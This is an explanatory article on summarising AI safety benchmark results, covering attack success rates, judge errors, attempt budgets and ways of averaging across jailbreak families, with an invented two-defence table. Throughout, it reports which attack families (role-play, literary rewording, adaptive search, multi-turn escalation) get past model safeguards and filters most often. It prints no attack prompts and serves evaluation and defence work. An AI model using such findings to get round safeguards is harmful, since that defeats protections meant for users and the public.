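# How to summarise AI safety benchmark results when attack families give very different outcomes

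## Attack families and the spread of results in safety tests

An AI safety benchmark is a standardised test of how often an AI system produces something it should refuse. Most of the systems tested are chatbots or other products that run on language models, which are programs that learn to write by training on large amounts of text. Developers train these models to turn down requests for help with weapons, fraud or abuse, but other people look for ways to get the help anyway, called attacks or, informally, jailbreaks. A system may withstand one kind of attack nearly every time and give way to another kind most of the time, yet benchmarks and leaderboards often publish a single number for each system. Summarising such unequal results in one short, true statement is a statistical problem, and medical researchers have faced much the same one since they began to combine clinical trials that disagreed.

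### From harmful goals to a table of rates

A test starts from a list of harmful goals, each written as a request that the system should refuse. The testers then apply attacks to the goals. An attack family is a group of attacks that use the same general technique, such as role-play templates or escalation over several turns of a conversation. The defence is whatever the testers are attacking, which can be a model's safety training, an added filter, or the whole system. A judge decides whether each attack succeeded. The judge can be a person, a rule (such as a list of refusal phrases) or another model.

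The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful goals, for which the system gives the prohibited result. A lower rate is better for the defender. When a test runs several attack families against several defences, the results form a table with one success rate in each cell. Two cells are comparable only if they share a judge and an attack budget, which is the number of tries, queries or dollars the test allows the attacker. Changing the judge alone can greatly change the rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored one attack at 96.0% by keyword matching and at 2.7% with a language model as judge.

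Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) followed the whole procedure in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They first sent 264 unaltered requests, 24 from each of eleven harm areas such as violent crime, hate and privacy, to eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They then applied eleven attacks to the same requests and sent them again. A panel of language models judged the replies against a written standard. The models gave prohibited replies 11.08% of the time to the unaltered requests and 18.65% of the time to the attacked ones.

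Maple and colleagues distinguish harm areas from attack families. A harm area is what the attacker wants, and an attack family is how the attacker tries to get it. Any family can be used for any harm area. In the MLCommons data, the attack success rate ranged from 14.78% to 22.66% across harm areas, a span of about eight points. The span across attack categories was three times as wide. Role-play and template attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time and attacks that use structured wrappers 32.8%, while encodings, direct overrides and small perturbations of the text all fell between 12.0% and 14.9%. The overall rate of 18.65% falls between these two groups, so it doesn't describe either one.

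Some models may give harmless replies to encoded requests only because they cannot decode them, so a low rate does not necessarily show that the models recognised the danger. A more capable model with the same safety training could decode the requests and do worse.

### Sampling noise and real differences

Two cells in such a table can differ because of sampling noise or because the defence is weaker against one family than another. A test uses a limited number of prompts, and many models give varying replies to the same prompt, so a second run with fresh prompts would produce somewhat different rates even if the defence were unchanged. Differences between families' true success rates, as distinct from this noise, are called heterogeneity.

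The size of the noise is easy to estimate. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. A single attempt, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, then has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* attempts has that variance divided by *n*, and its square root is the binomial standard error:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If an attack family succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, the observed rate is 20% and the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, or four percentage points. Roughly 95% of repeated tests would land within two standard errors of the true rate, so the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 28%. A score of 24 in 100 for a second family would not be good evidence that the second family is stronger, because the four-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 5.9 points.

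The binomial formula for the standard error is unreliable when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. With no successes in 100 attempts, it gives a standard error of zero, although a true success rate of nearly 3% would still produce that result one time in twenty. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but benchmarks often test the same few goals with many attacks, or with many variants of one attack. If a goal is easy for a model to refuse, attempts on it will tend to fail every time, so a thousand attempts on 24 goals carry less information than a thousand attempts on a thousand goals. The binomial standard error is therefore best read as a minimum.

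Using four times as many prompts halves the standard error but doesn't reduce heterogeneity. As a test grows, each cell's measured rate approaches its true rate, and the true rates stay as far apart as before. A very large benchmark can therefore give an overall average that is precise to a tenth of a point and still be a poor guide to what will happen under any particular attack.

### How wide the spread is in practice

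*TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest published grid of attacks and defences. It reports results for 19 attacks against 29 defences, all on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. With Prompt Guard, a classifier that screens prompts before they reach the model, attack success rates ranged from 1% to 69%. Eight of the 19 attacks succeeded on at most 3% of goals, and three succeeded on at least half.

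Noise cannot explain the 68-point gap between the extremes, because the benchmark has 342 harmful goals and the standard error of each success rate is therefore at most 2.7 points. Nor can a difference in the strength of the attacks explain it, at least for the most telling pair. With no defence, an attack that works by iterative refinement succeeded on 74% of goals, and one that works by adaptive search succeeded on 72%. The filter reduced the first to 1% but the second only to 69%.

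The undefended rate is also worth checking for low cells. Another of the nineteen attacks succeeded on 2% of goals with the filter on, but on only 11% without it, so the filter made much less difference there than it did for the attack that dropped from 74% to 1%.

Other defences in the grid are also uneven, but against different attacks. A perplexity filter, which blocks text that looks statistically improbable, cut the success rate of an optimised-suffix attack from 58% to 3%, but that of a multi-turn attack in ordinary language only from 77% to 55%. (The paper's discussion gives 33% for the last figure, but its table has 55%.) Chen and colleagues describe a "generalization crisis" in defences, and even the two methods they praise for strong all-round performance, RA-LLM and ICD, each do badly against one attack. RA-LLM let through 52% of adaptive-search attempts, compared with 23% for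 ICD. ICD let through 53% of attempts that merely reword the request, compared with 35% for RA-LLM.

Vicuna-7B is far behind current models, so these percentages should not be applied to a product on sale in 2026. The reason for the pattern may well still apply, though. A filter that reacts to a surface feature of an attack will stop the attacks that have the feature and miss those that lack it.

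The grid also shows how much the results depend on how testers define a family. Iterative refinement and adaptive search both adjust the prompt to the system under attack, so a coarse scheme could reasonably group them. The filter's success rate for the merged family would be 35%, which doesn't match its rate for either method alone. The benchmark's designers choose the families, and results can vary within a family as well as between families.

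Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, found a comparable gap in 31 models from the leading developers, so the wide spread is not limited to old models and add-on filters. They took harmful requests from an existing MLCommons collection and had a language model rewrite them in five literary and scholarly styles without changing the harmful goal. A panel of three models judged the replies by majority vote. The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time. The rewritten ones succeeded 36.8% of the time in the weakest style and 64.7% in the strongest (65.0% in the paper's abstract). Because the goals were the same, the gap of 33 points or more comes from the wording.

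A benchmark made up only of plain requests would have given these 31 models a headline score of about 4%, and one made up only of the strongest style would have given them about 65%. Both figures would have been correct. The gap also varied a good deal between developers. According to Galisai and colleagues, it was 14 points for Anthropic's models and 72.5 for Moonshot AI's. The spread therefore depends partly on the defence, and a description of a defence that omits it leaves out a difference between products.

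Harm areas made little difference in the MLCommons data, but they can matter a great deal when a developer has put special effort into defending one of them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body for advanced AI, records how long the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for a given model. A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works across a range of malicious requests and extracts answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. On the same model, the experts needed about 10 minutes for requests outside biology and about 5 hours for biological misuse. The institute's explanations are that some safeguards, such as additional monitoring models, cover only one category of request, and that a category with few innocent uses is easier to defend without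 annoying ordinary customers.

These times are much weaker evidence than a success rate over hundreds of goals. Each is the length of one search by one skilled team, so it has no standard error, and a lucky idea could have shortened it. Davies (2025), who heads the institute's attack team, calls time a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*. Attacks outside biology can also take much longer than ten minutes. In May 2026 the same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Still, a thirtyfold difference on a single model is hard to attribute to luck, and it fits with what the institute knows about how developers spend their effort. Differences between models can be even larger. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI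 estimated the cost of reliably breaking four leading models under identical conditions, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold.

### Two defences and six attack families

The example below uses invented numbers and is easier to follow than a grid of 551 cells. Two imaginary defences, A and B, protect the same model. Each faces the same 1,000 prompts from six attack families, with the same judge and attack budget.

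| Attack family | Prompts per defence | Successes against A | Rate for A | Successes against B | Rate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 400 | 4 | 1% | 60 | 15% |
| Role-play templates | 200 | 6 | 3% | 36 | 18% |
| Encodings | 100 | 5 | 5% | 20 | 20% |
| Optimised suffixes | 100 | 4 | 4% | 22 | 22% |
| Multi-turn escalation | 100 | 45 | 45% | 25 | 25% |
| Adaptive search | 100 | 80 | 80% | 35 | 35% |

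Plain requests involve no trick, but they count as a family here because a defence has to deal with them too. The (imaginary) designers chose to make them 40% of the prompts, and this share is not an estimate of what real users send.

Defence A resembles the Prompt Guard row in *TeleAI-Safety*. It stops at least 95% of attempts in four families but lets through nearly half of the multi-turn attempts and four fifths of the adaptive searches. Defence B is mediocre against every family. It lets through 15% of plain requests, a poor result by most developers' standards, but no more than 35% of attempts in any family.

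Some of the differences in the table are small enough to be noise. Defence A's 5% for encodings and 4% for optimised suffixes differ by one point, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.9 points. But A does better than B in the first four families, by 14 to 18 points, and B does better in the last two, by 20 and 45 points. Under the binomial formula, all six differences between the defences are at least three standard errors from zero. More prompts would make the rates more precise but would be very unlikely to change which defence does better in each family.

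The disagreement between the rows is real, and a buyer has to choose between A and B despite it. An average over prompts favours A, while an average over families narrowly favours B, so averaging does not settle the choice. A stops at least 95% of attempts in four of six attack families but fails against 80% of adaptive searches. A company whose users mostly type plain requests and a company that expects patient, skilled attackers could read the same twelve rates and reasonably buy different products. This leaves open which defence is safer and what single statement about each would be true.

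## When attack success rates can be compared at all

Any summary of the twelve rates for defences A and B, whether an average, a maximum or a ranking, makes sense only if the rates measure the same thing, and published rates often don't. One attack family may have a higher success rate than another only because its testers allowed more tries, used a more lenient judge or started from easier goals. The gap then looks like heterogeneity even though the defence is equally strong against both families. No later statistical step can distinguish this false heterogeneity from real heterogeneity.

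### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when two attack success rates can support a claim that one system is safer or one attack stronger. Its first example is a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive three years, against 40% on the standard drug. The new drug had the higher survival rate in the trial, but the claim that it is better concerns future patients, for whom the trial's rates are only estimates. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. A success rate on 200 test goals likewise estimates how the system would behave on goals and attempts outside the test.

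Their next premise is that "attack success rate" can refer to different estimands. The estimand depends on the threat model (the attacker's knowledge, access and resources), the population of goals, the rule for scoring several attempts as one success or failure, and the standard for judging a reply prohibited.

Comparing two estimates makes sense only if it would make sense to compare the quantities they estimate (their estimands). Chouldechova and colleagues call this condition conceptual coherence. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another fails the condition, and a larger trial would not fix this.

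They add a second condition, measurement validity, which concerns accuracy. The test goals have to represent the intended population, and the judge has to apply the intended standard. Confidence intervals don't protect against failures of either kind, because they describe sampling noise, not bias. In their view, conceptual coherence and measurement validity are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. They treat conceptual coherence as necessary but are less strict about measurement validity, since testers can correct for an error whose size they know.

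In a comparison of attack families, the attacks must differ, but everything else that defines the quantity being estimated should match, or the testers should have the records to adjust for the differences. This requirement does not apply to testing that only looks for examples of bad behaviour, because one success proves a weakness whatever the rate.

### The number of tries

The paper's main example is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta, in which the newer attack scored 89% and the older one 31%. For the newer attack, the testers drew 392 replies per goal, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted the goal as reached if that reply passed the judge. The older attack got one reply per goal. So the 89% is close to an estimate of how often at least one of 392 tries succeeds, while the 31% estimates how often a single try does.

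The effect of tries alone is easy to derive. Let *p* be the probability that one try succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With a 1% chance per try and 392 tries, it is 98%. A benchmark that allowed one family ten tries and another family one try could therefore show a 35-point gap between two attacks that are equally effective, each with a 5% chance per try.

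Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B, fifty times each, with the model set to vary its replies widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged successful. In an earlier study of 17 attacks on the same model, the best attack reached 88% using about fifty tries, and most of the others were below 60%. That study tried the unaltered requests only once each. The two studies' judges were not identical, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. Even so, much of the success that the earlier study attributed to the attacks may have come from repeated tries.

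Putting a benchmark's average single-try rate into the formula gives too high a ten-try rate whenever goals differ in difficulty, because all the tries on a goal share that goal's difficulty. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time on 10 of 100 goals and never on the other 90. The average single-try rate is 5%, as before, so the formula gives a ten-try rate of 40%. The actual rate is about 10%, because ten tries will succeed at least once on nearly all of the 10 weak goals and on none of the others.

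Adaptive attacks break the assumption that tries are independent, because each new prompt depends on earlier replies. Later tries may be better than early ones, or the search may stay stuck on a poor idea. Repeating a prompt also adds little if the model always gives its most likely reply, because the answers will be almost identical.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, account for differences between goals. They assume that the probability of success on a single try varies across goals according to a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. The share of goals missed after *N* tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^−α. A small α means that many goals have a success probability near zero, so the success rate climbs slowly. If α is 0.4 and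 an attack has missed 50% of goals after 100 tries, it will have missed about 50% × (1/10)^0.4 = 20% after 1,000, so its success rate rises from 50% to about 80%.

One paper's method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries from data on 100, with an average error of 1.66 points (1.25 in the paper's introduction), against 12.04 for a simpler method. Testers can therefore adjust for unequal numbers of tries if they recorded the number of successes for each goal and if each try was a fresh draw, not a step in an adaptive search. Success rates also rise at different speeds for different attacks. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on a single try but a higher one by the fifteenth.

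He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, directly measured how attack success rates rise with more calls to the target model. They gave eleven attacks the same limit of 100 calls, on 200 goals and five models, and had one judge score the replies. On Llama 3.1 8B, a tree-search attack had succeeded on 60.5% of goals after five calls, compared with 43.5% for an attack by random variation. After 100 calls, the random attack led by 96.0% to 91.5%. The early gap is about three and a half standard errors under the binomial formula, and the late gap is just under two. The data show clearly that the tree search lost its lead, but less clearly that it fell behind.

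Attacks with the same limit on calls to the target can still use different amounts of other resources. One rewriting attack needed only 3.9 calls to the target on average, but it made many more to its own model. He et al. note that their count omits prompt length, the price of access and the human work of writing templates, and that they did not test multi-turn attacks. A budget in dollars could include some of these costs.

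Nguyen and colleagues saw a much larger swing when they changed the budgets of two attacks on Vicuna-7B. In their main benchmark, a rewriting attack had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for a fictional-scenario attack. When both could offer at most five replies per goal, the rewriting attack's rate was 16% and the fictional-scenario attack's was 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

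### The judge

The same study shows how much success rates can vary with the judge. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 goals and scored the results with three procedures. The average success rate was 68.3% under keyword matching, 20.0% under a classifier trained on human preferences, and 26.8% under a language model with written criteria. The procedures also differed in how they chose among replies when an attack had produced several, so the judges alone may not account for all of the variation.

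No single conversion factor would reconcile the three judges' scores. The translation attack's success rate fell from 96.0% under the keyword judge to 2.7% under the language model. The researchers read the 50 final replies this attack drew from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those replies contain no refusal phrase, but they give no help either. The fictional-scenario attack's success count rose between the two trained judges, from none of 150 cases under the classifier to 56 under the language model.

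Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly prohibited replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it lets pass. The rate that the judge reports mixes correct flags with false ones:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

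true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same formula for language-model judges, with both error rates estimated from a human-labelled sample.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example that can be used to test the correction. Two systems, called X and Y here, both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% for X and 60% for Y. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on X's replies, and 90% and 70% on Y's. The correction gives (0.46 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.76 + 0.84 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50% for X and (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50% for Y, which removes the 14-point gap.

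Suppose the testers had measured the judge's errors only on X and reused them for Y. Y's corrected rate would be (0.60 + 0.84 − 1) / 0.60 = 73%, and the correction would have widened a false gap from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this failure in real data. In a comparison of two language models on biology exam questions, a correction with shared error rates favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The task was marking answers rather than spotting harm, but the algebra is the same. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a judge that guesses and small for a weak judge, so a weak judge magnifies every error.

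Judges can err at different rates on different attacks and systems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack, counting plain requests as one. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies to plain requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model from Google. The paper also multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the share of flagged replies that people agreed were harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after this adjustment.

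These accuracies are lower than they would be on a whole benchmark, because Schwinn and colleagues labelled only replies that an automatic judge had already flagged. This leaves out the clear refusals that almost any judge gets right. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 700 replies at random from their full set. Their language-model judges, which also had a checklist for each goal, agreed with two human experts between 88.5% and 97.1% of the time. Both findings can be true, because a judge may be reliable overall but poor on the borderline replies that some attacks produce in large numbers.

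The correction fails at very low rates. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on customer-transaction agents, a judge reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula can only return zero or less when the reported rate is zero. In the invented table, Defence A's reported rate for plain requests is 1%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, its corrected rate would be −2%, which is impossible. A negative rate means that the specificity measured elsewhere is wrong for these replies, or that the noise is larger than the signal.

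Judge errors also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, then 50 tries that all produce harmless replies have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of at least one false success. Nguyen and colleagues use this example to argue that testers should check a judge on the complete procedure, including the selection among replies, rather than only on single replies.

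### The goals

A success rate also depends on whether the goals are ones a system ought to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests on which earlier researchers had reported success rates of 31% to 52% with no attack. One of the requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests in the political activities category would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not in two. The earlier researchers had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models, despite the company's explicit ban on political activities. Since only one of the ten requests clearly called for a refusal under the policy, those rates are weak evidence of how often the models broke it.

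Huang and colleagues reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and the sets of goals those studies used. They found goals that models do not refuse anyway, goals wrapped in artificial scenarios, goals whose answers are just as useful for innocent purposes, and goals too vague to score. They kept 200 of 1,823 candidates and reworded most of those. For each goal, they wrote a checklist of the things and steps a useful answer must contain. The best attack scored about 30% on this benchmark, although scores above 90% had been reported for some attacks elsewhere.

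Both the goals and the scoring changed between the 90% and 30% results, so the drop does not measure the effect of the goals alone. Huang and colleagues define the attack success rate as the average share of checklist points that the replies contain. A score of 30% could mean complete answers to 30% of the goals or partial answers to all of them, so it should not be averaged with yes-or-no rates. Their best attack also ran on only two of the five models, because it needs access to a model's internals.

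Differences in goals are a particular problem when comparing harm areas. If the fraud requests are blunter than the privacy requests, a difference in success rates may reflect only the wording. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The eight-point span between harm areas in the MLCommons data may have this cause, because each area has its own 24 requests. This problem doesn't affect the wider span between attack categories, because every attack started from the same requests.

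### Repeat runs

Running the same test twice can give different results. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a model's decision to refuse or comply changed between runs 7.8% of the time at the model's least random setting, and 19.4% of the time at a common higher setting. A single run misclassified 7.6% of prompts.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, tested how often a successful prompt keeps succeeding by running four attacks on five open models. They counted a success only if the judge returned a harmful verdict ten times in a row. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. The gap disappeared when they removed all randomness from the judge, so the instability came from its verdicts on borderline replies. With the judge at its most random setting, the ten-verdict rate of a multi-turn attack fell from 86% to 32%. The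 ranking of the attacks mostly stayed the same.

The absolute figures are less reliable than they look because it is unclear how many prompts were tested. The main text describes a set of 10 prompts and the appendix describes one of 1,000, but the collection they came from contains only 100 harmful requests. If the set had 10 prompts, one changed verdict would move the success rate in a single run by 10 percentage points.

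Requiring ten successes out of ten also changes what is being measured. If a prompt succeeds half the time, independently, at least one of ten tries will succeed with probability 99.9%, and all ten with probability 0.1%. The first figure is relevant to an attacker who can retry freely and needs one answer, and the second to someone who wants a dependable tool. Nguyen and colleagues measured success for the retrying attacker by sending 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B and drawing 100 replies to each. In the main benchmark, with one reply each, none of the 50 had succeeded under any scoring procedure. With 100 replies, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the language model. One of the researchers read the replies and estimated about 42%.

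An overall attack success rate can be stable across repeated runs even when the rates for individual categories are not. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, ran the same 60 cases three times and got fairly similar totals. In 27 of its 30 risk categories, the number of successes varied by at most one. But each category has only about two cases, so a change of one success can move its rate by 50 percentage points. Any description of how results differ between categories depends on these less stable rates.

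### Reversals between attacks and between defended systems

Most of the reversals above are in rankings of attack methods. Changing the budget reordered the attacks in studies led by He, Feng and Nguyen, and changing the judge reordered them in studies led by Nguyen and Schwinn. Huang and colleagues found that one form of keyword scoring almost exactly reversed their ranking of the attacks that need no access to a model's internals. These results matter to someone choosing which attack to test with, but they do not show that the ranking of defended systems, which a buyer needs, changes as easily.

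The evidence on defended systems is thinner and more mixed. Nguyen and colleagues state that they found no reversal between models in their data. Under all three scoring procedures, Llama 2 had the lowest average success rate across the eight attacks, Qwen3 the next lowest and Vicuna the highest, although the rates themselves differed by a factor of two or more. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a contrary case from an earlier attack paper. Under a rule-based judge, one attack succeeded on 24% of goals against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

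The ranking of systems can also depend on the attack, even when the test conditions match. In He and colleagues' data, an encoding attack succeeded on 96.0% of goals against GPT-4o and 84.5% against Llama 3.1 8B, while a random-variation attack succeeded on 54.5% against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Llama. Within each attack, both models faced the same goals, judge and call limit. Unless the judge erred very differently on the two models, this reversal is real heterogeneity that repairing the test would not remove.

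### A test for combining two sets of results

The following steps decide whether the rates for two attack families, or for two defences, may enter one summary.

1. Write down for each rate what it estimates: which goals, how many tries, what counts as success over those tries, what access the attacker has, and what standard the judge applies. If the source does not give these, leave the rate out.
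2. Strike out the difference that the comparison is about, such as the attack family. If nothing else differs, go to step 4.
3. Adjust for each remaining difference from the records. Cut the longer run back to the shorter budget, keep only the goals that both tests share, and have one judge score all the saved replies. If the records do not allow this, show the two rates side by side and do not combine them.
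4. Check the judge against human labels on replies from each family and each defence separately, using the same number of tries as the test. If its error rates differ, correct each rate with its own.

One objection is that almost no published studies would meet this standard. Studies rarely report a judge's errors by attack and by system. Chouldechova and colleagues found that authors often define the success rate ambiguously, and that adjusting the results later is often infeasible unless the testers kept very detailed logs. A standard that excludes nearly all the evidence would be little use to someone choosing a defence this month.

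The standard requires attack success rates to measure the same quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and in French to measure the same thing in both. Conversely, an unchanged benchmark stops measuring the same thing once a developer has trained a model on its questions. The standard is hardest to meet when pooling results across papers. Evaluations such as *TeleAI-Safety* and the MLCommons benchmark, which run many attacks on the same goals with the same judge, already meet much of it.

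The reply is right that few grids can satisfy step 4 today. But some differences are still informative when the judge is unchecked, because its errors can produce only a limited gap. If two systems have the same true rate, the gap between their reported rates is a weighted average of the difference in the judge's sensitivity between the systems and the difference in its false-flag rate. At least one of those differences must be at least as large as the gap.

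For adaptive search in the invented table, defence A's reported rate is 80% and B's is 35%. If the defences were equally good, the judge's sensitivity or false-flag rate would have to differ by at least 45 points between A's replies and B's to produce that gap. A much smaller difference could produce A's leads of 14 to 18 points in the first four families. Schwinn and colleagues measured a 13-point difference in one judge's accuracy between two models, on replies chosen in a way that made them hard to judge. A buyer could reasonably accept B's advantage against adaptive search but ask for a sample of human labels before relying on A's advantage elsewhere.

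## What each way of averaging assumes, and what published leaderboards do

If the judge's verdicts match human labels, the twelve rates for defences A and B in the invented table are comparable and can be summarised together. The usual summary is an average, but each kind of average rests on a different assumption about how much each attack family matters.

### Four averages and the questions they answer

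Suppose a benchmark has *m* attack families. Family *j* has *nⱼ* prompts, of which *sⱼ* succeed, so its attack success rate is *rⱼ* = *sⱼ* / *nⱼ*. Four summaries of a defence are then:

prompt-weighted average = (*s₁* + … + *sₘ*) / (*n₁* + … + *nₘ*)

family-weighted average = (*r₁* + … + *rₘ*) / *m*

median = the middle rate when all *m* are in order, or the mean of the two middle rates if *m* is even

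threat-weighted average = *w₁r₁* + … + *wₘrₘ*

In the last formula, *wⱼ* is the share of future attempts that someone expects from family *j*, so the weights add up to 1. It gives no result until someone supplies those weights. The other three give these results for the invented table:

| Summary | Defence A | Defence B | Lower (better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-weighted average | 14.4% | 19.8% | A |
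| Family-weighted average | 23.0% | 22.5% | B |
| Median | 4.5% | 21.0% | A |

The prompt-weighted average is the share of all the test's prompts that succeeded, which was 144 of 1,000 against A and 198 of 1,000 against B. It predicts future performance only if future attempts come in the same mix. The designers of this imaginary test wrote 400 plain requests and 200 role-play prompts. If they had written 100 of each, every family would have counted equally and B would have come out ahead, with a success rate of 22.5% against it and 23.0% against A, even though neither defence had changed.

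The family-weighted average is the success rate of an attacker who is equally likely to pick any of the six families, which hardly any real attacker is. It doesn't depend on how many prompts the designers gave each family, but it is noisier than the prompt-weighted average because a family with 100 prompts counts as much as one with 400. By the binomial formula, B's family-weighted lead of 0.5 points has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so it is too small to separate the two defences. A's prompt-weighted lead of 5.4 points has a standard error of about 1.5 points and is too large to be noise.

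Machine learning researchers often call the prompt-weighted average a micro-average and the family-weighted average a macro-average. *A Safety Report*, a 2026 evaluation of AI models, gives macro-average safe rates of 91.59% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 88.06% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Meta-analysts often weight each rate by how precisely it is known, but those weights are also unrelated to what attackers do.

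The median describes the middle of the ranked attack families, so one faulty result, such as from an attack the judge can't score reliably, barely changes it. This also makes it a risky summary of security, because it can hide attacks that succeed very often. Defence A's median would still be 4.5% if multi-turn escalation and adaptive search both succeeded every time.

### Weights as claims about attackers

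The prompt-weighted and family-weighted averages are both threat-weighted averages. The first gives family *j* a weight of *nⱼ* divided by the total number of prompts, and the second gives every family a weight of 1/*m*. Anyone who uses either average to say which defence is safer is therefore making a claim about what attackers will do, perhaps without noticing.

The claim is easier to examine with a single unknown. Let *q* be the share of future attempts that come from the two hardest families, multi-turn escalation and adaptive search, split equally between them. The other four families share the remaining 1 − *q* equally. Defence A's mean rate is 62.5% in the two hard families and 3.25% in the other four. Defence B's is 30% in the hard families and 18.75% in the others. The expected success rates, in percentage points, are

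A: 3.25 + 59.25*q*

B: 18.75 + 11.25*q*

The two are equal when 48*q* = 15.5, so *q* = 0.323. Defence A is better when less than about 32% of attempts come from the hard families, and B is better above that. The hard families get 20% of the weight in the prompt-weighted average and 33.3% in the family-weighted average. B's lead in the family-weighted average is small because 33.3% is barely above 32.3%, where the two are equal.

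If one defence leads by *E* in the easy families and the other leads by *H* in the hard ones, the tipping weight is *E* / (*E* + *H*). Here that is 15.5 / (15.5 + 32.5).

Sampling noise in the twelve rates gives the tipping weight a standard error of about four points, so the data are compatible with a true value from about 24% to 40%. The tipping weight also depends on the assumed equal split of hard attempts. If they were all multi-turn escalation, where B leads by 20 points, A would be better up to 44%. If they were all adaptive search, where B leads by 45 points, A would be better only up to 26%. Despite this uncertainty, a buyer who expects 5% of attempts to be hard can choose A, and one who expects 60% can choose B.

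A success may also do more harm in some families than in others. Suppose patient attackers want worse things, so a success in the hard families does three times as much damage. The tipping weight then falls to 15.5 / (15.5 + 3 × 32.5), or about 14%. The buyer is now comparing expected harm rather than attack success rates. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a scheme that could help with such severity weights. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scheme rates a jailbreak by the capability it gives the attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy, much as security teams already score software flaws. A severity grade doesn't measure how often attackers will use the jailbreak.

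Evidence on frequency is harder to get. A company can count attacks in its own logs, but it will miss the ones that nobody recognised. Arena, a company known for ranking models by users' blind votes, used real conversations to build a safety leaderboard for AI agents in December 2026. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that Arena took 735 requests that a model should refuse from 180,000 conversations and ran each one five times on 15 open-weight models. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, with 18.9% for fraud and 11.6% for cyberattacks.

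If the 735 requests keep the proportions in which people made them, the 15% reflects what Arena's users ask for. It contains little information about how determined attackers would ask, because nobody followed up a refusal with a cleverer attempt. Researchers could use the sample to weight harm areas but not attack families.

Even good logs record attempts by attackers who have not yet adapted to the defence. Once attackers learn that adaptive search works on A, *q* will rise, and a defence chosen for last year's mix of attempts may be the wrong one.

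### Near-copies of a family

A family-weighted average depends on how the designers divide attacks into families. Suppose they split adaptive search into three slightly different versions and count each as a family, with the same rates as the original. The number of families rises from six to eight, and adaptive search's share of the weight rises from 1/6 to 3/8. Defence A's average rises from 23.0% to 37.3% and B's from 22.5% to 25.6%, which turns a tie into a lead of almost 12 points for B.

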